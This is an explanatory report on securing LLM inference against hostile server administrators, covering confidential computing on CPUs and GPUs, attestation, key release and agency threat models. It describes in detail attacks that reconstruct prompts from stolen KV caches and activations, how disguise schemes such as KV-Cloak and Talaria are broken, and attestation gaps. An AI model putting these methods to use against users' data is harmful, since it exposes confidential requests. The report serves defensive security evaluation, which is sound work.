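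The experiments measured success with BERTScore, which compares meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. When the attacker had the exact weights and had studied the model's behaviour beforehand, recovered texts scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on five models, whether the cache came from the first, middle or last layer. Recovery was less accurate when the attacker's weights did not match the model's. Against a further-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, an attacker with only the original weights scored 0.89 from the first layer, 0.26 from the middle and 0.76 from the last. Reading LLaMA-2-7B's cache with the weights of LLaMA-7B scored below 0.1, no better than guessing.

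Luo and colleagues also fed stolen caches back to the model and instructed it to repeat the earlier content. This attack required the cache from every layer and scored only 0.58 on average, but it often revealed what the conversation was about. A defence therefore has to make a stolen cache unusable as input to the model, as well as block exact reconstruction.

### Defences that disguise the numbers

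Researchers have tried to disguise activations and caches with less computation than encryption requires, for example by shuffling the numbers. *PermLLM* (2024) says its system "actually leaks very little information", partly because nobody could guess the right order among so many possibilities. Thomas and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need to guess the order, because a shuffled vector still contains the same numbers. The attacker can sort both the stolen vector and each candidate before comparing them. They recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of texts perfectly, even when both the numbers within each vector and the order of the vectors were shuffled. The result undermines PermLLM and two similar systems, STIP and Centaur.

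Luo and colleagues proposed a stronger scheme, KV-Cloak, which multiplies the cache by secret matrices and also shuffles each block of tokens. It reduced their own attacks to the level of guessing and usually added less than 1% to response times. A block of 16 tokens has about 21 trillion possible orders, which they cited as a barrier to working out the secret matrices.

In November 2026, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (*When Shuffling Fails*) broke KV-Cloak by choosing an input that shuffling does not affect. If all 16 tokens in a block are the same, their value vectors in the first layer are identical, so reordering them has no effect. Only the position of a marker still varies, which KV-Cloak adds to one row so that the server can later undo the disguise. This leaves the attacker with 16 cases instead of 21 trillion. The differences between those cases reveal enough about the secret matrices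 to unmask other users' requests.

Yi and colleagues tested the attack on 3,000 real prompts and eleven models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and recovered every token in the blocks they examined. They did not recover the tokens' order directly, so they used a language model to guess it for 602 prompts. The model put 28.6% of tokens in the right position and reproduced only one prompt exactly. The guessed texts still scored 0.947 on a measure of similarity in meaning, but the same tokens in random order scored 0.817, so much of the similarity came from the vocabulary alone. Order matters less for a password or an identity number. Given the surrounding text and 100 possible values, they identified the correct value with 97.5% accuracy.

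The attacker must be able to submit requests and read both their own and the victim's disguised caches, and KV-Cloak must use the same secrets for both. A host administrator with an ordinary user account could meet these conditions. Changing the secrets reduced recovery to 0.4% of tokens, but repeating the preparatory step restored it to 100%. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the vulnerability.

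Adding random noise has also performed poorly, because it can ruin the model before it hides the text. Luo and colleagues added noise to LLaMA-7B's cache until its score on a reading test fell from 0.646 to zero. Their attack still scored 0.99 from the last layer, but only 0.11 from the first. Nikolaou and colleagues offer a likely explanation, having proved that recovery succeeds as long as the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate states. Noise above that limit also blurs differences that the model needs. *Hidden No More*, a later version of the work by Thomas and colleagues, reports that their attack also works against noise-based defences. Huang and colleagues could still recover about 85% of tokens under Cape, a defence that randomly alters the prompt.

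A mask differs from ordinary noise because the system can subtract its effect later and get the exact answer. Huang and colleagues built Talaria, in which a confidential virtual machine keeps the text and the KV cache, masks the activations and sends them to an ordinary GPU for the heavy multiplications. Recovery of prompt tokens fell to 1.34%, and the model's answers did not change.

Talaria's published design has a weakness that these tests did not expose. It makes each mask, M, by combining the rows of a fixed matrix, B, which the GPU also holds. B has fewer rows than the activations have dimensions, so there is a nonzero matrix N for which BN = 0. Every mask then also satisfies MN = 0. If E stands for the true activations, the operator can calculate

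(E + M)N = EN,

which contains part of the activations without any mask. How much text this reveals depends on how many rows B has. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) identifies a related flaw in systems that build masks from a small, reused set of secret vectors, because the resulting noise is not truly random. Talaria's low recovery rate is therefore evidence against three existing attacks, but not against one designed for it. Huang and colleagues also assume that the operator follows the protocol, which a malicious administrator need not do.

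Newer schemes are meant to avoid these failures. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) describes AloePri, which replaces tokens according to a secret permutation and applies noise and further transformations to the model's weights. Its designers' tests against the sorting attack are useful, but KV-Cloak also passed its designers' tests before outsiders broke it.

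Encryption does not have the weakness that repeated words exposed, because its security does not depend on which text an attacker submits. Yi and colleagues built VeilKV, which encrypts stored caches and rejects altered ones. It took 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect a cache, compared with about 33 for KV-Cloak. Like disk encryption, VeilKV protects a cache in storage but not while the model is using it.

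### Differences between the laboratory and a government server

Most of these experiments used models with eight billion weights or fewer, and the tests on activations used mainly short prompts. Yi and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion weights but ran only the first layer of the largest. Nikolaou and colleagues found that different prompts also produced clearly different states in Llama-3.1-70B, which suggests that larger models are not inherently safer, but they did not reconstruct prompts from it. Reconstructing a report of several thousand tokens would take longer than reconstructing a 50-token prompt, and there would be more chances for an early mistake to spoil what follows.

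Nearly all the attacks require the model's weights or something close to them. This is a real obstacle for a storage administrator if the cache comes from a commercial model with secret weights. It is much less of an obstacle for the host administrator of an unprotected server, because the weights are in the same memory as everything else. A TEE that keeps the weights secret would therefore also make a stolen cache harder to read.

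The researchers also had clean data from models they ran themselves, and knew which layer and request it came from. A busy GPU processes many requests together and soon overwrites their activations, so an attacker would have to copy the right memory at the right moment and work out whose data it was. The KV cache is an easier target because it lasts longer and the serving software organises it in a regular way. Yi and colleagues read caches from vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, while it was running. They started with permission to read those caches, so their success rate does not show how often a real attacker could gain that access. They also did not test what still leaks when the memory is encrypted, which requires other kinds of attack.

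## How confidential computing is designed to exclude the host administrator

A hypervisor can normally read a virtual machine's memory because it manages that memory. It controls where on the server each machine's data is held, pauses and restarts the machines, and connects them to disks and networks. It keeps most of these functions under confidential computing. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* explains that the hypervisor still controls which virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, but cannot read or modify the memory's contents.

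AMD built this separation in stages. According to AMD (2020), its first version, SEV, introduced in 2016, encrypted each virtual machine's memory but left readable the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on at that moment. A 2017 version encrypted the registers too. AMD designed both versions for a hypervisor that might have security flaws but was not deliberately attacking the virtual machines it ran. SEV-SNP, which reached the market in 2021, is designed for a hostile hypervisor, such as one controlled by a rogue administrator or an intruder.

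Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, list what such a hypervisor can do. The table below pairs these powers, and a few more that AMD lists, with the mechanism that counters each one.

| Power on an ordinary server | Answer in SEV-SNP |
|---|---|
| Read the virtual machine's memory | The processor encrypts it with a key the hypervisor never has |
| Read or change registers when the machine pauses | The processor encrypts the saved registers and blocks changes to them |
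| Overwrite memory with junk or with an older copy | An ownership table blocks the write |
| Make two of the machine's addresses lead to the same memory | The ownership table allows only one address for each page |
| Swap the memory behind an address | The machine must accept each new page, so it notices the swap |
| Tell a device to read or write the machine's memory | The ownership table also applies to devices |
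| Move memory to disk and bring it back altered | A security processor checks each page on its return |
| Interrupt the machine at a harmful moment | Optional modes restrict interrupts |
| Give the machine false information about the processor | The security processor can check the information |
| Refuse to run the machine | None |

### A memory key for each virtual machine

The AMD Secure Processor is a small, separate processor with its own firmware, on the same chip as the main processor. When a virtual machine starts, the Secure Processor generates a random encryption key and loads it into the memory controller, which handles all data moving between the chip and memory. The controller encrypts data as it leaves the chip and decrypts it on return. Each memory access carries a number identifying its virtual machine, which the controller uses to select the key. No software on the main processor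 can read the keys, whatever its privileges.

A copy of the virtual machine's memory therefore contains only encrypted data. The analyst's report is still readable inside the processor, because its cores and caches work on unencrypted values.

The encryption also depends on the memory address, so the same data looks different when encrypted at two different addresses. But rewriting an old value to the same address produces the same encrypted data as before, so an administrator watching that address can tell that the value has returned. Researchers have built attacks that exploit this. Newer AMD processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which can stop the hypervisor from seeing even the encrypted data. The owner of a virtual machine can require the feature to be active before the machine starts, and Asad and colleagues note that the attestation report shows whether it is.

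Some memory has to stay open to the host because the virtual machine needs disks and a network. The virtual machine therefore marks each page of memory (a block of 4,096 bytes) as private or shared, and the hypervisor cannot override its choice. The host can read anything in a shared page, so software inside the virtual machine has to encrypt disk and network traffic before putting it there. Confidential computing therefore still requires ordinary disk and network encryption.

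### Ownership checks on memory pages

An administrator can do harm with encrypted memory without being able to read it. Suppose the analyst's virtual machine keeps a list of people who may open a report, and someone removes a name from it. A hostile hypervisor that had saved the older encrypted page could restore that page, and the removed person would regain access. Earlier versions of AMD's technology could not prevent this.

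SEV-SNP uses the Reverse Map Table to prevent the hypervisor from altering or remapping a virtual machine's private memory. The table has a 16-byte entry for every page, so it takes up about 4 GB on a server with 1 TB of memory. Each entry records who owns the page and at which of the owner's addresses it should appear. The processor checks the entry whenever software tries to write to a page, and whenever a protected virtual machine reads one of its private pages. It blocks the hypervisor from writing to pages that belong to a virtual machine. It does not check the hypervisor's reads, because they return only encrypted data.

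Swapping one page for another is harder to prevent, because the hypervisor still controls the tables that translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical locations. SEV-SNP therefore requires two steps to add a page. The hypervisor assigns the page, and then the virtual machine accepts it with an instruction that only the virtual machine can use. AMD shows how this exposes a swap:

1. The virtual machine has accepted physical page X at its address A and stored data there.
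2. A hostile hypervisor assigns another page, Y, to the same address. The processor automatically marks Y as not yet accepted.
3. The hypervisor changes its translation tables so that address A leads to Y.
4. The virtual machine reads address A. The processor finds a page that nobody has accepted and raises an error.
5. The virtual machine knows that it accepted a page at A earlier, so it can conclude that the hypervisor has interfered and shut itself down.

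The last step relies on the virtual machine's own operating system. If the operating system responded to the error by accepting Y, the hypervisor could switch between the two pages at any time. If it never accepts the same address twice, a read from private memory returns either what the machine last wrote there or an error.

### Registers and requests to the host

A virtual machine pauses many times a second so that the hypervisor can do something for it. Each time, the processor saves its registers, which may contain part of an encryption key or of the text the machine is handling. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read and edit the saved values. SEV-SNP encrypts them with the virtual machine's key and prevents the hypervisor from writing to the page that holds them.

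The hypervisor can no longer read the virtual machine's registers to find out what it is requesting, so the virtual machine writes its request in a shared page. It includes only the values that the hypervisor needs, and checks the reply before using it. Without this check, in AMD's example, the hypervisor could understate the size of a storage area, and the virtual machine would then set aside too little memory and overwrite the data that follows. The Secure Processor can verify such replies. Replies from disks and network cards are harder to verify, which is another reason to encrypt that traffic.

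SEV-SNP can also divide a virtual machine into four privilege levels. Code at the highest level can read all memory in the machine, while code at lower levels can read only what the highest level permits. Microsoft uses this feature in its Azure cloud to run a small layer of its own software beneath the customer's operating system, so that older systems can run in a confidential virtual machine with few changes. An agency that accepts such a layer has excluded the cloud company's administrators but still relies on the company's code. It should ask for attestation to measure that code, and for a chance to inspect it.

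### Where Intel's design differs

Intel's TDX also encrypts each virtual machine's memory and registers. It differs mainly in using the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs on the main processor in a mode the hypervisor cannot enter. The module manages the translation tables for private memory at the hypervisor's request, whereas AMD leaves those tables to the hypervisor and checks the result against its ownership table. Asad and colleagues consider the basic structure the same, with such differences mostly a matter of naming and firmware.

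AMD and Intel servers also produce attestation reports differently. AMD's Secure Processor writes and signs the report itself. On an Intel server, the TDX module writes the report and a separate protected program, the quoting enclave, signs it (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, *ENCLAVEX*, 2026). Intel calls the signed report a quote.

### How the GPU joins the protected area

Protecting the processor's memory would help the analyst little if the activations and KV cache were readable on the GPU. NVIDIA first offered a confidential mode on its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and also offers it on the newer Blackwell generation. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, whose software controls the GPU.

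NVIDIA has published little about the details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced them together from patents, from the parts of NVIDIA's driver whose code is public, and from experiments on an H100 attached to an SEV-SNP virtual machine. The GPU joins the protected area in four stages:

1. The GPU starts up and checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of its firmware, so that the host cannot load an altered version.
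2. The driver inside the virtual machine and a security processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
3. A firewall on the GPU closes off most of its control registers and nearly all of its memory. On an unprotected server, a host administrator can read both through the PCIe connection, which links the GPU to the processor.
4. A program in the virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report on its firmware and settings. If the report is acceptable, the user can allow work to start.

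After that, neither side can read the other's protected memory directly. To send a prompt to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies the encrypted prompt, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into its protected memory. Answers return the same way. Both sides count their messages, so the GPU would reject an old message that the host saved and resent.

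The prompt is unencrypted inside the GPU's memory because the GPU needs it in that form to compute at full speed, so only access rules protect it there. This is weaker than the protection for the processor's memory, where an administrator who got past the ownership checks would still find encrypted data. An administrator who got past the GPU's firewall could read the activations. Tapping the memory chips would be difficult because they sit in the same sealed package as the GPU, and Gu and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis.

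### Servers with several GPUs

Large models often need more than one GPU. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB, and the H100s that Gu and colleagues used have 80 GB of memory each. When a model is split across GPUs in the same server, its activations travel between them over a fast connection called NVLink.

NVIDIA's Hopper generation does not encrypt the NVLink connection between GPUs, a choice made to improve performance. In Protected PCIe mode, a single confidential virtual machine receives all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them, and attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose data on the connection, but adds that suitable equipment may be hard to obtain because the technology is proprietary.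 An administrator who works only through software would have no direct way to tap the wires.

Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed. NVIDIA says its B200 and B300 servers support this for up to eight GPUs. Software support came later than the hardware, and in August 2025 release notes from NVIDIA (2025) still listed protection for only a single B200. A user in a forum discussion, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, later reported a working system of eight B200s with driver version 590.

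NVIDIA describes a second method for securing the connection between the processor and the GPU in Hopper and Blackwell systems. The PCIe hardware would encrypt the traffic and the GPU would read the virtual machine's private memory directly, making the staging buffer unnecessary. According to Gu and colleagues, both generations still depended on the buffer as of driver 590, and Linux gained its first support for the newer method only in February 2026.

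| Where the data is | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Protected GPU memory | Unencrypted, behind a firewall | Unencrypted, behind a firewall |
| Connection to the processor | Encrypted through a staging buffer | Encrypted through a staging buffer as of driver 590 |
| Connections between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs, with suitable software |

A buyer should therefore ask for the driver and firmware versions as well as the chip name. NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protected area to a whole rack of GPUs, according to the company's marketing page *Confidential AI Solutions*.

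### What researchers could not inspect

Gu and colleagues tested the GPU's firewall by reading the GPU's entire register space, about 4.2 million positions, from the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of them returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what these registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them reveals something useful.

They also found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but not all the accompanying information. A hostile host could see when commands were waiting and might be able to repeat, skip or reorder them. The time a transfer took gave some indication of its size. The host cannot alter the command to clear memory that a program no longer needs, but it could tamper with the signal that the clearing is finished. This is a concern on a shared server because another program may use the memory next.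 They did not obtain a user's prompt or a model's weights through any of these weaknesses, all of which they reported to NVIDIA.

The largest gap in their analysis is the path that carries prompts and weights. It runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs, and the relevant parts of its code are secret. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch encryption keys and call encryption functions, which fits the design described above. They could not confirm that CUDA protects everything it should, so they rated this path as unknown and called their description of it "reasoned speculation". The GPU's firmware is also secret, and they could not establish with certainty which of two security processors produces the attestation report.

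Unless an agency can negotiate access to the code, it has to rely on NVIDIA's assurances about an important part of the protection, though this does not mean the protection is faulty.

### How attestation works

All these protections work only if the host has turned them on, which the agency can check through attestation. Attestation begins by measuring the software.

As an SEV-SNP virtual machine starts, the Secure Processor calculates a hash of its initial memory. A hash is a short number computed from data in such a way that any change to the data produces a different number. The calculation goes page by page:

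Dₙ = SHA-384(Dₙ₋₁, hash of page n, address, type, permissions)

Here SHA-384 is the hash function and Dₙ is the result after n pages. Each result feeds into the next, so the final result depends on every byte, the location of each page and the order in which the pages are loaded. Changing one letter in the start-up settings would change the final result completely.

The Secure Processor puts the final hash in the attestation report and signs the report. It derives its signing key from the firmware's version numbers and a secret that AMD builds into each chip, so a chip running old firmware cannot sign a report as if its firmware were up to date. The verifier, the party checking the report, confirms the signature through a chain of certificates in which AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy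 of AMD's root certificate, because an attacker on the network could supply a false one along with a false report. The scheme also depends on the chip's secret remaining confidential, and researchers have extracted it from the first generation of SEV-SNP processors.

A genuine attestation report could still be an old one that someone has saved, so the verifier sends a random number, and the virtual machine has the Secure Processor include it in a new report. The report has 64 bytes for such data, which can also hold the hash of a public key the virtual machine has just created. The analyst's software can then encrypt the classified report with that key, knowing that only the virtual machine described in the attestation report has the matching private key.

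A valid signature on an attestation report proves only that the report came from genuine hardware. An administrator can load a doctored operating system onto a genuine AMD processor, which will correctly measure it and sign the result. The verifier can detect the tampering only by comparing the measurement with the expected value. The agency needs to know that value in advance, which requires software that comes out identical each time someone builds it. A different timestamp in one file is enough to change the measurement. The verifier also has to check the settings, including that debugging is off.

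A measurement that matches the expected value cannot show that the software is free of flaws or hidden functions, and it normally covers only part of the software on an AI server. In a typical SEV-SNP launch, the measurement includes the firmware, the core of the operating system, a small initial file system and the start-up settings. It does not include programs loaded from disk later, which could include the model server, so the measured software must check those programs before running them.

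The GPU needs a separate check. It signs up to 64 measurements with a key that traces back to a secret built into the chip, and the verifier compares them with reference values from NVIDIA. In the setup Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier downloads those values and checks for revoked certificates through NVIDIA's online service. AMD and Intel also distribute their certificates online, so an air-gapped agency has to bring in the reference values, certificates and revocation data by hand.

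### Key release in NIST's draft

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report known as NIST IR 8320E, gives a worked example of these steps. Its prototype runs a small diabetes model in an Intel TDX virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud. The owner encrypts the model beforehand, so the virtual machine needs the key to use it. Intel's online verification service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the quote. A key broker then releases or withholds the key, which is stored in a separate key management system.

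1. The program in the virtual machine creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and includes the public key in its request for attestation. It obtains a signed quote from TDX and sends it to Intel Trust Authority.
2. Intel Trust Authority checks the quote and returns a token, a signed statement of what it found. The token also contains the program's public key.
3. The program sends the token to the key broker and asks for the key to the model.
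4. The broker compares the token with the reference values in its policy. If they all match, it asks the key management system for the key, and that system applies a policy of its own. If both policies allow it, the broker encrypts the key so that only the holder of the program's private key can read it, and sends it back.
5. The program decrypts the key with its private key, and then decrypts the model.

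Suppose a host administrator adds a few lines to the virtual machine's software to save a copy of every request. The first three steps still succeed. The processor is genuine, so TDX produces a valid quote, and Intel Trust Authority returns a token that accurately records the altered measurement. At step 4, the broker finds that the measurement does not match its reference value, so the model stays encrypted and the altered machine cannot run it.

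Stealing a token would not help the administrator, because the broker would encrypt its answer with the public key in the token, and the matching private key never leaves the original virtual machine.

However, the policy in the draft's demonstration would not detect the altered software. It requires the request to come from a TDX machine but lists no expected measurements, so any software on genuine TDX hardware would satisfy it. Only the key management system's separate policy could stop the release, and the draft gives no example of one. The accompanying text also says that the policy requires up-to-date firmware, but the setting that would enforce this is switched off. An agency that copied the example unchanged would verify the type of processor but not the software running on it.

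Bartock and colleagues say they kept the demonstration simple by storing passwords in an unencrypted file and connecting to the broker without verifying its identity. The model classifies a patient as "high-risk" from a set of sample values. The prototype has no GPU, but a real deployment of a language model would also have to attest the GPU before releasing a key.

The key in this example protects the model, which is mainly the model owner's concern. The analyst's agency would also want to protect its questions on their way to the virtual machine, and could encrypt them with a public key from the attestation report. Encrypting the model file does not protect a question sent over an unencrypted connection, although the draft argues that encrypting the model indirectly protects the data it processes.

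Key release also moves power from the host administrator to whoever runs the broker, who can change the policy or replace the reference values. Bartock and colleagues expect a system administrator to set up the keys and encrypt the model before uploading it, so this administrator handles the unencrypted model. If the same person also ran the host, the hardware barrier would achieve little. The broker and the key management system can check each other only if different people control them.

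According to the announcement of the report by Bartock and colleagues, NIST released the draft on May 29, 2026 and invited comments until July 13. It was still a draft in late August, and no final version seems to have appeared since. One of its three authors works for Intel, whose products perform most of the steps, but the draft says other products could serve the same purpose.

### Access from inside the virtual machine

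Key release can also limit what a guest administrator can access, if the broker gives keys to a particular program and not to the whole virtual machine. Many operators run AI services with Kubernetes, a program that starts and manages software across a group of servers. Its administrators can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine, which gives them the same access as a guest administrator. Schambach and colleagues built a system that releases keys to particular programs because of this weakness.

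In the system Schambach and colleagues built, a component in the virtual machine's operating system measures the AI program itself, and a separate service releases the decryption keys only after approving that measurement. They also disabled the operating system's functions for copying memory, which an administrator could otherwise use to extract the keys. Because the design relies on the virtual machine's operating system to keep out its own administrators, that operating system must be attested and the administrators must be unable to change it. The researchers presented this as a design and measured its speed, but did not report having attackers try to break it.

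### Comparison with homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption would exclude the administrator without relying on protected hardware. If E(a) and E(b) are the encrypted forms of two numbers, a server can use them to calculate E(a + b) and E(a × b) without learning a or b. In principle, a server could run a language model this way, as a very long series of additions and multiplications. An analyst would send an encrypted question and receive an encrypted answer, and only the analyst's key could decrypt either. An administrator who copied all the server's memory or took the machine apart would still be unable to read the data.

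The method is too slow for large models because it needs so much computation. These schemes hide each number by adding a small random error, which grows with every multiplication. The server has to run a slow procedure to reduce the error before it spoils the result. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 70 billion multiplications for each token, and each one takes far more work on encrypted numbers than on ordinary ones. Language models also use functions such as exponentials, which these schemes can only approximate with more additions and multiplications.

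Homomorphic encryption keeps the question secret but does not by itself prove that the server ran the right model, a problem that attestation addresses. A dishonest operator could substitute a cheaper or doctored model, and the analyst would receive a correctly encrypted wrong answer. Detecting the substitution requires a separate cryptographic proof of the computation, which adds more overhead. A TEE is fast enough for large models because the processor and GPU work on unencrypted data, which is encrypted mainly as it moves between them. In exchange, the agency has to trust the companies that make the chips.

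## What official and technical analyses include in the threat model

Security agencies and suppliers disagree about how much protection confidential computing gives, partly because they have different attackers in mind. In its October 2025 paper, ANSSI distinguishes four:

- Another tenant runs a program or virtual machine on the same server, and should be able to reach only that. On the analyst's server, this could be another office's software.
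- A malicious administrator, such as a rogue employee, controls the host.
- A physical attacker has access to the server itself and can read its memory directly or tap the connections between its parts. ANSSI's example is a malicious cloud company.
- The manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain such as a chip foundry, can copy the secret keys built into the hardware. ANSSI also includes anyone powerful enough to coerce a supplier.

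One person can fit several of these descriptions. ANSSI notes that a tenant who breaks out of a virtual machine may gain an administrator's powers. An agency that leaves its server racks unlocked, as the NSA sometimes did, also gives its administrators a chance to attack the hardware physically.

### Which attackers each analysis covers

The table compares ANSSI's paper with three other analyses. *Confidential computing* (2025) is a brief from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is guidance for running AI models in confidential virtual machines. The fourth is the design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

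| Attacker | ANSSI | NCSC | NVIDIA | Pattern Labs and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Yes, as an extra layer | Yes, by implication | Not named | Yes, unless the isolation has a flaw |
| Malicious administrator | Partly; not against targeted, active attacks | Yes, if the hardware works as promised | Yes, against ordinary administrative tools | Yes, unless the TEE has a flaw |
| Physical attacker | No | Not discussed | No | A remaining risk, possibly out of scope |
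| Manufacturer or supply chain | No | No; the customer must trust the manufacturer | Not named | A remaining risk, possibly out of scope |

NVIDIA qualifies its "yes" about administrators, writing that people with privileged access should not see model weights, keys or memory "through normal platform control". It does not claim protection against side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation, such as its timing, that can reveal the data. The claim covers an administrator who copies memory, but not one who times the processor's operations to infer a secret. Kashyap's claim about administrators with every credential therefore goes further than NVIDIA's own guidance. A second version of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, for systems that use Kubernetes, has almost the same exclusions.

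Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls every machine, network and storage system outside the trusted execution environment (TEE). They also list ways the TEE itself could fail, including side channels, physical access and tampered components. They write that some of these risks may be out of scope but do not specify which.

The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to ensure that reading the data is no longer an "economically or logically viable attack". Whether a system meets that standard depends on who wants the data. An attack that costs too much for a thief selling customer records could be worthwhile for an intelligence service that wants one particular report.

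ANSSI and NVIDIA both exclude physical attacks from the threat model. By contrast, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of an online guide to AI security, repeats a claim by the company Vaultody that hardware enclaves (another name for TEEs) are "tamper-proof against physical access", but buyers should not rely on this claim.

### Why the French and Swiss agencies disagree

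ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It tells users who face that threat to avoid shared infrastructure run by a provider they cannot trust, and suggests dedicated hardware instead, with confidential computing as an added protection. The NCSC writes that from a technical security perspective "there is no reason not to use" confidential computing, and recommends it for security-critical applications wherever it is feasible and affordable.

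Much of this difference comes from the attackers they assume. ANSSI considers a cloud company that may be hostile and has physical possession of the servers, while the NCSC considers a customer who already uses a cloud company and has to accept its assurances. For that customer, removing the company's routine access to the data is a clear improvement. The NCSC also considers whether a cloud company could conspire with a chipmaker, and judges that this would be extremely difficult, let alone keeping it secret. But it does not discuss a cloud company attacking the hardware in its own building, which would not require the chipmaker's help.

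The agencies also address different questions. ANSSI asks whether confidential computing can replace trust in the provider and concludes that it cannot. The NCSC mainly asks whether customers should use it, and ANSSI largely agrees with the NCSC on that question. ANSSI advises cloud users to turn on confidential virtual machines where available, because they make it harder for administrators to read memory and for other tenants to exploit side channels.

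The Swiss NCSC and ANSSI disagree about what an operator can do through software alone. The NCSC writes that the cloud provider "fundamentally has no way of accessing the data" and therefore bears no responsibility for a compromise. It calls many side-channel attacks theoretical. ANSSI writes that confidential computing has too many known vulnerabilities to guard effectively against an active attacker. Several of the attacks ANSSI cites were published in 2024, and the Swiss brief was revised in May 2025, so the papers' dates do not explain the disagreement.

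For classified data, ANSSI's view is the safer guide. A foreign intelligence service can spend years preparing an attack on one system, so an attack that has worked only in a laboratory still matters. ANSSI also examined what cloud companies allow their customers to verify, which the NCSC did not. It found that no TEE of this kind had passed an evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products, and that the scheme had no set of requirements for one. Buyers therefore have to rely on manufacturers' documents and on researchers who look for flaws. ANSSI also says that confidential computing alone does not satisfy France's SecNumCloud rules for cloud services.

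ANSSI's advice is not entirely consistent. It tells users not to rely on confidential computing against a hostile provider, but also says that users who expect active attacks from the host must attest all the software and hardware they depend on, release secrets only after that check, and install fixes for the latest known attacks. These steps are best read as minimum conditions, since ANSSI does not claim that they are enough.

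ANSSI wrote mainly about commercial clouds, and an agency with its own data centre is in a better position. A rogue host administrator there is a single employee who does not own the building, so the agency can still lock the server room, choose the firmware and install fixes promptly. The administrator could still attack through software, but would have fewer advantages than a hostile cloud company.

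### How a rogue administrator could insert software

ANSSI also objects that attestation on cloud services does not cover all the relevant software. The launch measurement leaves out memory pages that the host adds later, so each program has to verify the next before starting it, in a chain from the measured code up to the model server.

In October 2025, ANSSI wrote that customers could not verify this whole chain on any cloud service offering confidential virtual machines. It described several gaps:

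- The cloud company supplies the virtual machine's firmware, which is the first code to run. Customers often cannot read it or make it check the next program against their own certificate.
- Customers cannot always use their own certificate to sign the kernel, the core of the operating system, or the program that loads it.
- A virtual TPM, a software imitation of a security chip, stores the measurements of later steps. Customers cannot inspect its code, and some companies run it outside the confidential virtual machine, next to the hypervisor.
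- The checks usually stop once the kernel has started, but the model server starts after that.

Suppose the analyst's server has the last gap, so its virtual disk is not protected against changes. A host administrator edits the model server's program file so that it saves a copy of every request. The firmware and kernel are unchanged, so the attestation report matches the expected values and the key broker releases the key. The virtual machine then starts the altered model server, which can read the analyst's report even though the administrator has not broken any encryption.

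ANSSI's remedy for this gap is to have the kernel also measure the main file system. It says customers who control a whole physical server can already close all these gaps, but doing so securely takes expert engineering. TEEs that protect a single program have less software to verify, and some cloud companies let customers control all of it. But ANSSI notes that these TEEs do not support GPUs, so they are a poor fit for large language models.

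### People who remain trusted

Even a complete chain of checks proves only that the approved software is running. Several people could still expose the analyst's report without attacking the TEE.

Whoever builds the guest image, the package of software that runs in the virtual machine, decides what happens to the data there. In NVIDIA's scheme the model's supplier builds the image, and the scheme does not protect against a malicious image. NVIDIA also excludes applications that log what users send and flaws in the software that runs the model.

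A guest administrator, or an intruder who exploits a weakness in the guest, can read the report from inside. ANSSI notes that confidential computing does not protect against weak passwords or badly configured applications. Any monitoring software that the cloud company installs in the virtual machine with high privileges also puts the company back inside the boundary.

The key broker's operator can hand the key to the wrong machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit a key service's access policy can, in practice, decrypt what the key protects. In their example, an intruder takes over a model owner's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted model, identifies its key, edits the policy to grant themselves access and decrypts the model. The same steps would expose the analyst's documents if an agency stored them in the same way.

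Whoever sets the attestation policy decides which measurements are acceptable and can cause harm through neglect as well as malice. If the agency withdraws a version of its software because of a security flaw but leaves that version's measurement on the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

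### Remedies and their costs

A reproducible build reduces the need to trust whoever builds the image. One party builds the software from source code and publishes the result. The others build it independently from the same source and check that the copies are identical, since a hidden addition would make them differ. Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that every stage must be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the final image. This takes considerable work, and someone still has to read the source code, because the copies will also match if the source itself contains harmful code. The parties also have to vet the compiler and any outside libraries, which could introduce the same flaw into every copy.

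Splitting duties limits what any one person can do. NVIDIA's guidance assigns key release to a separate authority that does not, by default, administer the host or the virtual machine. An agency could also require two people to approve each change to the attestation policy, but it would then need more cleared staff, and urgent repairs could take longer. Two people can still conspire, and the NSA's reforms after Snowden showed that staff do not always follow such rules.

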